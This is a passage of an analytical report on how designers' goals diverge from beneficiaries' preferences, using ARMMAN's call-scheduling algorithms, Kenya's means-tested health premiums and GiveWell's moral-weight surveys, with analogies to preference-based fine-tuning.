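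Many real women are in this group. Kilkari finds its subscribers through government pregnancy registries, which recorded an average of only 21% of pregnancies across 13 states, according to *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*. Research on the service has similar gaps. *Freedom within a cage* (Scott, Shinde and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews about phone use with 29 mothers in rural Madhya Pradesh, all of whom had at least some access to a phone and moderate to high listening records. *Another voice in the crowd*, also based on interviews with 29 Kilkari subscribers, excluded women whose calls were rarely or never answered, because they could have said little about the messages. This was reasonable, but it meant the study missed much of what those women could have said about why the messages hadn't reached them.

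The same arithmetic applies to preference-based fine-tuning. A developer could weight each woman's comparisons by one divided by her chance of supplying them. Comparisons from women who rarely respond would then count for more in the loss, but the weighting would do nothing for women who supply none.

### What the trials measured

The pilot with 23,003 women produced the best-known result from ARMMAN's programme, an improvement of about 30%. Ismail and colleagues call it an increase in listenership, but Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, counted only the weekly drops in engagement that the calls prevented. Compared with no extra calls, the software prevented 622 of 1,944 drops, which is roughly one extra engaged week for every 12 women in its group. The evidence that it did better than calling women in rotation was weaker (p = 0.098)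 than the evidence that it did better than no extra calls (p = 0.044).

In the first week, the software made all of its calls to women who were not engaged, compared with 64% of calls under rotation. By week seven, 31% of those women had become engaged, against 14% under rotation. But the software drew these women from only a few groups. The researchers had sorted women into clusters by past behaviour, and the software chose from four of them, favouring those with a good predicted chance of responding, while rotation chose from 20. Mate and colleagues collected no feedback from the women, so the trial can't show whether they welcomed the calls.

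When Ismail and colleagues did their fieldwork, the developers were testing two updated models against rotation, and the early gap was smaller than it had been in the pilot. The researchers give no figures, but they suggest that the newer model may have been choosing poorer and less engaged women, in which case a smaller gain might be worth more. Nobody had shown that it was choosing such women. The later trial with 9,000 women that Verma and colleagues report doesn't settle the matter, because it had no rotation group.

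There is also evidence that the engagement-based system missed women in need. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) used data on 2,127 ARMMAN beneficiaries in Mumbai. Many of the calls were going to women with the two lowest health-risk scores, who had plenty of other resources and stood to gain very little. To fix this, the researchers let a health expert, a manager of the live calls, review who was getting them and say which groups should get more. The software then computed a new reward function that moved calls to high-risk women. The expert's judgment was needed because listening records don't show who is at risk.

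Newer trials have measured health behaviour directly. One, with 34,453 women, linked live calls to taking calcium after the birth, but who remained in the comparison matters as much as the result. Dasgupta and colleagues report the numbers at each step. Removing inactive women left 19,970, and a woman was eligible for a call only if she had answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks. The software chose 4,495 women to call, and 3,469 picked up. The researchers kept the 1,496 women who gave birth after the call, and 701 of them answered the survey. In the control group, the software marked another 4,495 women it would have called. Of these, 1,901 met the condition on birth dates and 850 answered the survey.

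Everyone in the first group had answered a call from a health worker, but nobody had called the control group, so the researchers couldn't exclude the women in it who would not have answered. Women who take such calls may also be more inclined to take their calcium. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on the software's priority score and compared only women who answered the survey, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it. The calcium result also comes from only the first two of three cohorts. The third showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to the women in it having listened more from the start. Verma and colleagues report that some interviews didn't take place because the mother was unavailable or had lost the pregnancy, so the trial provides little evidence about women in those situations.

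A separate randomised trial tested Kilkari's recorded messages without AI. *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding, but 33.7% of women offered the messages had used a reversible contraceptive since the birth, compared with 30.0% of women who were not. The messages seem to have changed one habit but not the other, so hours of listening are at best a rough guide to health.

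### Pick-ups, listening time and dropout

*Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women* quotes a woman in a mobile health pilot in Punjab who attended only the first call. She had taken it on a neighbour's phone, but the neighbours then went out to work, and the number on file was her husband's. In a call log, she would look like someone who tried the service once and gave it up, even though she had wanted it enough to borrow a phone.

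Developers treat clicks, listening time, dropout and other behaviour as signs of what people want, and call this implicit feedback. It is attractive because it costs nothing to collect and doesn't require anyone to read or fill in a form. But it reveals a preference only if the person had a real choice. For a phone message, this means the person had the phone, knew what the call was and could have listened.

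| What the log shows | As a preference | As a matter of access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody picked up | She doesn't want the messages | No credit, no signal, or someone else has the phone |
| Someone hung up early | She knows the advice already | She was busy at work, or a child answered |
| Someone listened to the end | She found it useful | Her husband listened, and she may not have heard it |
| No click on a link | The topic doesn't interest her | She can't read it or has no mobile data |
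| She left the programme | She asked to stop | A rule removed her, or her number changed |

Hanging up is usually better evidence of a preference than not answering, because someone at least had the phone in hand. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40% of women enrolled with ARMMAN failed to stay on the line for more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered. Some of them were probably bored, but we can't tell how many from the log, because husbands picked up so many of the calls. Some husbands recorded the messages and played them to their wives later, so a wife did not always miss out when her husband answered.

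Asking about access directly can also mislead. One mother told Scott and colleagues, "I have got full freedom" to use the phone. She nominally owned the family's handset, but her husband kept it all day. In another couple, the wife had the phone only in the mornings and evenings, and her husband answered every incoming call. Either woman would miss a call at noon because she didn't have the phone.

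These differences are related to wealth. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, looked at how many attempts it took to get a Kilkari call answered. By the fifth attempt, 60% of the richest fifth of subscribers had answered, but only 40% of the poorest fifth. They point to lost credit, flat batteries, weak networks and frequent changes of SIM card. A developer who treated answered calls as preferences would conclude that richer families care more about health advice.

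Pick-ups can still help with a modest task such as choosing when to call. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm that learns what they call each mother's preferred time. It assumes that women follow a few shared patterns, so one woman's pick-ups help to predict another's. After three weeks of calls at random times, the algorithm chose call times for about 6,500 women in Odisha for two weeks. They picked up 46.3% of calls, against 44.8% in a similar group still called at random times. The gain is real but small, and developers had told Ismail and colleagues that changing the time of messages didn't raise engagement. About 7% of the women in each group answered no calls during the test, so the algorithm had to choose their times from other women's habits. The analysis also left out women who had dropped out.

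Dropout is the hardest signal to interpret, because in some programmes it isn't the woman's decision. Kilkari tries each subscriber up to nine times a week, but Lalan and colleagues found that about 23% still weren't reached. The system automatically removes anyone who listens to less than 25% of the messages for six weeks in a row. This avoids using capacity on wrong or disconnected numbers, which is reasonable for a service with millions of subscribers. But of the women who enrolled in Odisha in January 2022, more than half were off the service within six months. At the time of the ethnography, mMitra staff stopped the recorded messages only for people who had asked them to. "Dropout" could therefore mean a refusal in mMitra's data and a flat battery in Kilkari's. Mohan and colleagues warn that Kilkari's removals may fall mostly on marginalised women, which would leave any later model to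 learn from those with better phones.

A follow-up by Verma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often access was the obstacle. They asked people about a live call from a year earlier, and 28 of the 134 who remembered it, about a fifth, said they had been helped by a corrected due date, a new time slot or a new phone number. The share may well be higher among all the women the programme called, since those with unreliable phones were less likely to answer a year later.

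Home visits can reach women whom no phone call reaches. In part of Odisha, community health workers visited randomly chosen Kilkari subscribers to encourage them to listen. Lalan and colleagues found that listening rose by 16%, compared with 5% after automated reminder calls. But women confirmed each visit by placing a missed call, so the 148 confirmed visits were to women who could get hold of a phone. To learn what women without access to a phone prefer, a programme would have to record their answers during the visit. Visiting 20 of the 200 women without phones in the earlier example, chosen at random, would raise each woman's chance of being heard from zero to 10%, and each answer could then count for ten women.

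## What harm has followed when a system's goals were set without the people it serves?

Mothers in ARMMAN's programme kept getting their recorded messages even when the software did not select them for a live call, but in Kenya a wrong prediction can leave a family unable to afford hospital care. Since October 2024 the Social Health Authority, the country's public health insurer, has used a statistical model to set premiums for households that don't live on a salary. The model predicts a household's means from 43 traits, such as the kind of roof it has and whether it owns a radio. The household then owes 2.75% of the predicted amount, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

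This model learned from survey data on what households consume, not from preference comparisons of its outputs by annotators or LLM judges. But no model can predict every household correctly, so the designers had to choose how to count its errors, and that choice affects who pays too much. As in preference-based fine-tuning, someone other than the beneficiary decided what training should minimize.

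### Estimating income from a roof and a radio

More than 80% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip. Under the previous insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, they could join for a flat 500 shillings a month, but few did. The new law made registration compulsory and tied the premium to income, but the government had no record of most people's income.

Proxy means testing is a method that Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped to formalise in the 1990s. A statistician takes a survey of households' traits and consumption, finds the weights that best predict consumption from traits, and uses them to estimate the consumption of households where nobody has measured it. Governments in Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda have used the method, mostly to decide who gets a benefit. Kenya uses it to bill households, and according to The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine,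 this is the first system in Kenya meant to assess nearly every household.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports audited the model with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, and published the audit in *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The government had published a formula in March 2024, but not the list of traits or the data behind it. Africa Uncensored requested them in August 2025 under Kenya's access-to-information law, but the Authority responded only after the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it disclosed the type of regression, the 43 traits and the data set (a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households), but not the weights.

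The reporters therefore estimated the weights themselves. They obtained the survey, separated urban from rural households as the Authority does, fitted a regression to 80% of each group and tested it on the other 20%. Academics at three universities reviewed the work. The rebuilt model may still differ from the real one, since the Authority may have adjusted its data or results in ways it didn't disclose. Real applicants also fill in the form themselves, and may answer differently from people talking to a surveyor. But the rebuilt model fits the survey about as well as a model in a working paper co-written by a researcher who helped develop the Authority's system, so it is probably close to the real one.

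### What the audit found

The model accounted for 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households (R² = 0.66) and 46% among rural ones (R² = 0.46), which is ordinary for a proxy means test. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got 16% of them right. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest households.

Lighthouse Reports also counted exclusion errors, in which the model classifies a poor household as not poor. The model made this error for 39% of the households in the poorest 40%. A lottery that picked 40% of all households at random would miss 60% of the poor ones. The traits the model uses therefore help identify poor households, but not reliably enough to bill a family with any confidence. The model missed more than half of the poorest quarter, while a lottery that picked a quarter of households would miss 75%. A report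 for AusAid, Australia's aid agency, found that proxy means tests in four countries missed between 44% and 71% of poor households, so Kenya's does not look unusually bad.

Poor households were more likely to be missed if they had something that usually goes with money, such as electricity or a head who had finished secondary school. One elderly farmer in the survey lives with his wife in Murang'a County. They drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. But they have a covered toilet and a radio, and he had one year of vocational school. All three raise the estimate, and under the model they would have to pay more than two and a half times what they should.

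### Why least squares overcharges the poor

Suppose five households give identical answers on the form, but their true monthly means are 12,000, 20,000, 25,000, 38,000 and 55,000 shillings. The model has to give all five the same prediction. Least squares, the method behind the Authority's regression, minimizes the total of squared errors, so the prediction is their average, 30,000. Each household then owes 825 shillings. The poorest pays two and a half times the 330 it should owe, and the richest pays little more than half of the roughly 1,513 it should owe.

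(The Authority's model predicts the logarithm of consumption per person. Working with logarithms would lower the shared prediction here to about 26,300, and the poorest household would still pay more than twice what it should.)

The same thing happens across the whole population. Let $y$ be a household's actual consumption on the logarithmic scale, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. The errors that least squares leaves behind are uncorrelated with its predictions, and it follows that, roughly,

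$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid y]\approx\bar y+R^2\,(y-\bar y)$$

With an R² of 1, predictions would be exact. With an R² of 0.46, the average prediction covers only 46% of the distance between the typical household and the actual one. A rural household that consumes a quarter of what a typical one does would, on average, get a prediction of about 53% of the typical level, or a little over twice its real consumption. For an urban household in the same position, the prediction would be about 1.6 times too high. (This assumes that the audit's R² figures apply to logarithms, as the model's formula suggests.)

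Squared error is not the only option. Designers can make overestimates and underestimates count differently:

$$L(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases}a\,(\hat y-y)&\text{if the prediction is too high}\\[4pt] b\,(y-\hat y)&\text{if the prediction is too low}\end{cases}$$

The best prediction has about a quarter of similar households below it if $a$ is three times $b$, and about three quarters if $b$ is three times $a$.

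| What counts as the worse error | Shared prediction | Premium | Poorest household pays | Richest household pays | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (least squares) | 30,000 | 825 | 6.9% of its means | 1.5% | 4,125 |
| Overestimates, by three to one | 20,000 | 550 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2,750 |
| Underestimates, by three to one | 38,000 | 1,045 | 8.7% | 1.9% | 5,225 |

If every household paid exactly 2.75% of its true means, the total would be 4,125 shillings. Least squares raises the same total but charges some households too much and others too little. Protecting the poorest household reduces revenue by a third, which taxpayers or other members would have to make up. The households on 12,000 and 55,000 gave the same answers, so none of the three rules can distinguish them without better information.

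### Which error the government preferred

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy advising the Ministry of Health, told the reporters that the designers knew about this trade-off. They could try to classify poor households correctly and underestimate some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overestimate more poor ones. He said the government chose the second option. He argued that a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", whereas a poor person with a high bill will appeal and get it corrected.

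An engineer who helped build the model told The Elephant that the government later asked for "a higher yield so that people contribute more". In the table, counting underestimates as worse than overestimates makes people contribute more and takes the largest share from the poorest household.

The evidence for a deliberate tilt is weaker than these accounts suggest. The regression the Authority disclosed is ordinary least squares, with no extra weight on rich households, and the rebuilt version still undercharges most of the wealthiest. The choice Khaoya described may have affected another part of the system, or it may only have meant accepting the formula's errors because they seemed easier to live with than other errors, but either way the poorest households had to complain.

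Informal workers don't appear among the people the Authority says it consulted, who came from the ministry, universities, research institutions and development partners. They might have accepted some overcharging to keep the insurer solvent, or preferred the old flat fee, but nobody seems to have asked them before the launch.

### A warning days before the launch

The Authority had hired IDinsight, a data consultancy that has also surveyed aid recipients about their own priorities, to examine the model. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues (2026) published passages from IDinsight's report in *Hiding Behind AI*. The report, delivered at the end of September 2024, called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and highly likely to miscalculate what they should pay. The government's survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and several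 economic shocks had hit Kenya since it was conducted.

No newer national data existed, so IDinsight recommended managing the risks in the short term and giving people a way to contest their premiums. It also proposed a different model that first sorts households into low, middle and high income, then places each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules then override some of the results. For example, any household whose head is retired or out of work goes into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

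IDinsight estimated that its changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but it declined to guarantee any overall improvement. When Lighthouse Reports applied the changes to the rebuilt model, the share of households placed in the right band fell from 54% with the original regression to 47% with the two-step version, and a larger share of low-income households was overcharged. These results don't necessarily conflict, because IDinsight had collected some new data, while the reporters tested on the 2021 survey. But both suggest that no adjustment available at the time would have fixed the problem for the poorest.

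It isn't clear whether the changes ever went into use. IDinsight said implementing them was up to others, and in November 2025 the Authority described the original regression as its current model.

### The Authority's defence

On 6 May 2026, two days after the investigation came out, the Authority replied, arguing mainly that the old scheme was worse, Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Under that scheme, an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid a flat 500, or 5% of income, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. Charging everyone the same percentage is fairer in principle, and nothing in the audit contradicts that. The audit also didn't compare the means test with a flat fee or any other system.

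The Authority also gave figures for what informal households are assessed to pay each month:

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of households | Means implied by the 2.75% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | Up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | About 18,200 to 30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | About 36,400 to 127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | Above about 127,300 |

The Authority concluded that the model places most households in low bands. But these figures are the model's outputs, and the dispute is whether they match what families have. The household on 12,000 shillings that pays 825 would be among the 92% the Authority presents as paying little. The table also implies that about 54% of households owe more than the old flat fee.

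The minimum premium causes a separate problem that even a perfect model wouldn't solve. A family with 6,000 shillings a month owes at least 300, or 5%, the same rate that the Authority criticised in the old scheme. The government pays the full premium for households that its social protection records identify as destitute, so this affects poor families who are not on those records.

People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) quotes the Authority's aim of "minimising both exclusion errors" and inclusion errors, meaning subsidies given to households that don't need them. Better data could reduce both, but with its current data the Authority can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

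### What families lost

Peris Nduta washed other people's clothes for a living near Nairobi's Dandora landfill. She avoided the insurance scheme until she fell and badly broke her leg. The model set her premium at 650 shillings a month, and the hospital told her to pay for a whole year, 7,800 shillings. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home, and she had the operation a week later. She told the reporters that if she has 650 shillings, her children's food comes first, and she hasn't been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

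A community health volunteer who registers dozens of people a week in a poor part of Nairobi said that most of them are also charged 650 shillings, and that some people have died at home because they couldn't pay. The reporters don't estimate how many people have died this way, and individual cases can't show how many of these families would have been insured under the old fee. People who haven't paid can still get basic and emergency care, so the harm is mainly to those who need hospital treatment such as Nduta's operation.

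The low number of people paying suggests that the problem is widespread. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) cites the Authority's count of 16.81 million principal members at the end of March 2026, 12.6 million in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector. Only 4.78 million were active contributors. Employers deduct premiums from salaries, so if nearly all the formal members were paying, only about 600,000 informal members were, or one in twenty. Wrong predictions can't be the only reason, because few informal workers joined the old scheme either, and hospitals' complaints about unpaid claims also discourage people from paying.

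### What complaints could change

Khaoya's argument depends on appeals. Someone whose premium is too high has to realise it's wrong, know how to appeal, and be well enough to wait for an answer. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while pregnant and used the automated appeal line. Lighthouse Reports writes that her appeal failed and nobody told her why. The Authority says any member can request a review and get a prompt response, and that it is making the process simpler and faster. Its statement, as Bosire reports it, doesn't include how many people have appealed or succeeded.

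A successful appeal changes one household's premium but not the model's weights. The Authority could use the corrected cases as training data, which would turn appeals into a kind of feedback. That feedback would come only from people who appeal, much as ARMMAN's survey responses came only from women who answered the phone.

The scheme first required a full year's premium in advance, but officials allowed monthly payments after widespread feedback, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Relief for informal sector workers as health ministry okays monthly SHA remittances*. The Standard's *How state plans to improve SHA services* reports that Kenya's deputy president has also promised a new means-testing tool. But on 25 November 2026, Africa Check still described the scheme as using a questionnaire about housing and household composition, with a rate of 2.75% and a minimum of 300 shillings.

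The courts may offer another route. That same month, in a case brought by a surgeon, the High Court struck down a separate 2% fee for the health information system because the government had introduced it without adequate public participation, as allAfrica's *High Court Declares 2pc Hims Fee Deducted From Sha Unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The judge gave the government 120 days to put this right. The ruling doesn't affect the means test, but it shows that a Kenyan court can reject a health charge because of how officials adopted it, without deciding whether the amount is fair.

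### Two other Kenyan programmes

Poor households can also be left out when people, rather than a regression, select who gets help. In 2020/21 the old insurer began offering free cover to poor households, aiming for one million in the first phase. Some counties used a proxy means test, and others relied on community health volunteers and village elders who knew the families. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief based on interviews with officials and others involved, found that local politicians had influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters, and that some eligible households were left out.

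The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed the biometric registration (recording a physical trait such as fingerprints) needed for effective cover. Many didn't know they were enrolled, because it was unclear whether the insurer, the county or the national government was supposed to tell them. Complaints could do little to fix this, because these families didn't know they had a benefit to complain about, and the counties that drew up the lists weren't told which households had been enrolled. The brief recommends outreach, better shared records and a standard electronic means test that communities help to check.

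In July 2026 President William Ruto announced that Kenya would abandon the means-tested university funding it introduced in 2023 and fund all students. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) quotes him as saying the model "made most of our universities almost close down". Political pressure could therefore end a means test, but Ruto cited harm to the universities, not to students whose families the test had misjudged. Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to reconsider the health insurance scheme too, on behalf of Kenyans who say it has made care harder to get.

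## How far do designers' values differ from beneficiaries' when both are measured?

In 2019 the consultancy IDinsight asked poor people in Kenya and Ghana to choose between saving lives and giving families cash. It did this for GiveWell, an American organization that advises donors on where their money will do the most good. GiveWell had already recorded its staff's answers to the same question, so the values of people who direct aid can be compared with those of people who might receive it.

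GiveWell's numbers serve the same purpose as a reward function, although the case involves no AI. GiveWell uses them to convert every outcome into points, then funds the programme that yields the most points per dollar.

### From staff opinions to a survey

GiveWell compares programmes that do different kinds of good, such as malaria programmes that prevent deaths and cash programmes that let poor families buy more. To put these on one scale, it gives each outcome a moral weight, which is its value relative to doubling one person's consumption for a year, which counts as 1. If averting a death has a weight of 50, it is worth as much as doubling 50 people's consumption for a year. The weights help GiveWell decide where to direct money, which totalled $427 million between February 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

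For several years GiveWell invited all its staff to submit weights for different outcomes and used the median. In August 2019 it valued averting the death of a child under five at 47 and of anyone older at 85. This reversed the ranking of most other analysts, who treated a child's death as one to two times as bad as an adult's (GiveWell, 2017).

GiveWell (2025) describes two problems with this method. Staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights could shift when employees came or went. GiveWell looked for research on what people in poor countries thought and found very little, so it paid $474,374 for a survey. GiveWell warned in *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* that the results might not be very reliable, because answers in four small pilots had changed a lot with the wording of the questions.

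### What IDinsight asked

IDinsight interviewed 1,820 poor adults in four parts of Kenya and Ghana between May and September 2019. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost* that average consumption was $329 per person a year and that 44% of respondents could read and write. IDinsight chose the respondents to resemble clients of the charities GiveWell recommends, though they were not clients themselves.

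One set of questions measured willingness to pay. The interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would cut this to 15. Respondents said how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments over the ten years. Parents and carers also answered for one child in the household. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. If 200 people each paid $204 for a reduction of 5 in 1,000, they would expect to prevent one death between them, so economists calculate the "value of a statistical life" as

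$$\frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}}=\frac{\$204}{0.005}\approx\$40{,}800$$

IDinsight then divided by $286, roughly what a person in a household receiving cash from the charity GiveDirectly consumes in a year. This gives a moral weight of about 143.

In another exercise, respondents chose between two programmes for their community. For example, programme A would save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while programme B would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Choosing A meant valuing one more child's life above five more cash transfers. Each respondent made three choices with varying numbers. If someone always chose to save more lives, the interviewer raised the difference to 1,000 transfers and then to 10,000, or $10 million for one life.

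The researchers estimated an exchange rate from these choices with a logit model:

$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\Delta L+b\,\Delta C)}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the number of extra lives A saves, $\Delta C$ is the number of extra transfers it provides (negative if B provides more), and $a/b$ is the value of a life in transfers. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a reward that adds lives and cash at the same exchange rate for everyone. The estimate was 91 transfers per child's life, or a moral weight of 318. The figure for older people came from further choices between saving people of different ages.

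GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) lists the results alongside the GiveWell staff's weights. The table below also includes the average of the two methods, which matches the central estimates in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*.

| Source of the weights | Death averted, under five | Death averted, five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff median, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
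| Survey, choices between lives and cash | 318 | 167 |
| Average of the two survey methods | 230 | 142 |
| GiveWell's weights from November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

On average, respondents valued a young child's life at 4.9 times the staff's figure and an older person's at 1.7 times. They also valued children's lives above older people's, the reverse of the staff's ranking. GiveWell then roughly doubled its weight for young children, but this was still less than half the survey average. It said that it had other reasons for giving health more weight, and that it chose round, equal numbers because it was so uncertain.

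### When the weights reverse a decision

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. One would avert the deaths of 20 young children, and the other would double 1,500 people's consumption for a year.

| Weight of a death averted | Value of the health programme | Value of the cash programme | Funder chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 1,500 | Cash |
| 100 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 1,500 | Health |

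The decision changes at a weight of 75. The staff's weight for young children was below that and both survey estimates were above it, so the choice depends on whose values the funder uses. If the 20 people were adults, the staff's weight of 85 would make the health programme worth 1,700, and staff and respondents would favour the same choice.

The change made less difference in practice. GiveWell tested other plausible weights in 2019 and found they would not greatly alter how it planned to divide its money among its charities. IDinsight calculated that adopting the survey's results in full would have reordered GiveWell's list, putting three charities that save young children at the top. The weights may matter more for programmes not on the list. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* acknowledges that valuing a death averted at about 100 doublings makes it harder for programmes that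 raise incomes to qualify. GiveWell expects that some programmes it now rejects would qualify if it doubled the value it places on consumption.

### How large is the gap?

The figure of 318 is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from about 16 to 620, which includes the staff's 47. The choices between lives and cash imply a weight of about 51 in Kenya, almost the same as the staff's, and about 700 in Ghana. The errors are even larger for each country than for the whole sample, so neither number means much by itself. In the willingness-to-pay answers, by contrast, Kenyans valued a young child's life about 1.6 times as highly as Ghanaians did. It is therefore hard to say which country's respondents value children's lives more, let alone how much either group differs from GiveWell's staff.

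The willingness-to-pay figures are more precise, but they depend on people understanding small risks. IDinsight used only the roughly 62% of respondents who passed its comprehension tests. In the full sample, only 34% correctly said at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000, although more than 90% did so after at most two explanations. People should also pay about twice as much for twice the protection, but those who first heard about a risk reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only 48% more than those who first heard about 5 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, which would cut the calculated value of a life to a fifteenth of what it was. Redfern and colleagues fairly point out that educated people in rich countries also struggle with such questions, but the figures still depend heavily on which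 risk reduction the interviewer describes.

The results for young children are more stable than those for older people. Before the main survey, IDinsight (2019) compared its pilot results with the staff's weights in dollars. Pilot respondents valued a young child's life at $28,486 and an older person's at $18,377, while the staff medians were $14,300 and $29,821. Respondents in both the pilot and the main survey put young children first and valued them more than the staff did. Pilot respondents valued older people less than the staff did, but main survey respondents valued them more.

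Respondents also chose differently for themselves (IDinsight calls these "private preferences") and for their community ("moral preferences"). When buying medicine for themselves, people aged 40 and over valued their own lives about 86% as much as younger adults valued theirs. When choosing for their community, respondents favoured the young so strongly that the model gave people over 40 a negative value. Redfern and colleagues sensibly don't take this literally, since nobody they interviewed argued that older people's lives were bad for the community. A funder who wants to follow beneficiaries' preferences still has to decide whether to use what they would buy for themselves or what they think is fair.

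### The 2025 pilots

In 2019, about 38% of respondents chose to save one more child even when the alternative was 10,000 more cash transfers. These are never-switchers, people who keep choosing the same option however large the alternative becomes. Another 8% always chose cash, and the remaining 54% switched at some point.

In January 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and test better ways of asking. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) explains that the weights depend heavily on how it treats never-switchers. After interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, IDinsight ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and in Bahraich in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The plan was to interview about 100 people in each country. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* lists the techniques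 it tried:

| Technique | What happens | What it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | The respondent explains the choice in her own words | Misunderstanding |
| Certainty scale | She says how sure she is of her answer | Guesses that look like firm views |
| Cheap talk | The interviewer warns that people often answer imaginary questions unrealistically | Exaggeration |
| Time to think | She has time to consider before answering | Snap judgments |
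| Inferred valuation | She predicts what other people would choose and can earn a reward | The wish to look generous |
| Bayesian truth serum | She answers and predicts others' answers, and scores more if her answer is commoner than people predicted | Careless or insincere answers |

None of the techniques made answers more consistent than in 2019. IDinsight suggests that many people either hold deep moral convictions or refuse to engage with the comparison. This could explain why the techniques failed, since they can help someone who has an exchange rate in mind but reports it badly, but can't produce one for a person who has never formed it or who thinks there shouldn't be one.

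About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of extra cash recipients. That share had barely changed from 24% six years earlier. The overall figure of 38% from that time combined Kenya with Ghana, where the share was 52%.

The pilots also included anaemia and family planning. Many people would not name any number of cash transfers that they would prefer to reducing anaemia in children. Almost everyone refused to give up access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant, no matter how much cash was offered. IDinsight had more success when it guided people through imagining the situation and then asked what they would pay. It recommends keeping the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions for weighing lives against money.

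### What does a refusal to switch mean?

Alice Redfern, who managed the work at IDinsight, argued in a talk on the 2019 results that many never-switchers were taking a clear moral position. She described one person in Migori County, Kenya, who would rather spend all the money on one sick child than give cash to everyone in the country. Some respondents said that any child might grow up to lead or support the whole community. Others, some for religious reasons, said that life can't be compared with money. These are recognisable moral views, and there is no obvious reason to give them less weight because they complicate the calculation.

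Confusion alone is unlikely to explain the refusals. In the choices between lives and cash, 95% of respondents rejected a programme that was plainly worse, and 92% gave the same answer when the interviewer repeated a question. But Redfern and colleagues found that some never-switchers doubted how the cash would be handed out or used. Such a person may think that money is very valuable to a poor family and still expect most of it to go astray. Her answer would then reflect her doubts about the programme, which a moral weight is supposed to leave out.

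The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In early versions, IDinsight asked directly whether to save a life or give a certain number of cash transfers, and people tended to always choose saving the life. More were willing to trade lives against cash when both programmes saved some lives and gave some cash. Respondents may also worry about seeming callous to the interviewer.

GiveWell (2020) wrote of the survey, "we don't really trust the results as providing a coherent and accurate picture." In the data, the value for children aged seven and eight was much higher than for those aged six or nine, probably because the samples were small. GiveWell accepted that valuing a life above $10 million could be a true preference but said this did not help to divide a limited budget. It also noted that people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine. This is only weak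 evidence that they value their health less than they say, because they may not know how well the medicine works.

In its reply, *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*, IDinsight emphasises that many people in the 2025 pilots explained their refusals as moral commitments, and that the Kenyan results were close to those of 2019. IDinsight thinks this strengthens the case for willingness-to-pay questions and should ease some of GiveWell's doubts.

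The repeated result makes random error less likely. But distrust of cash programmes or a habit of giving the respectable answer could also last six years. The family planning results complicate the argument from the sanctity of life, because respondents in that case were protecting access to contraception. They may believe no one should lose such access for other people's gain, or they may dislike any question that asks them to take something important from somebody. The interviews show that conviction and distrust both occur, but they can't show how many people in the whole sample had each reason.

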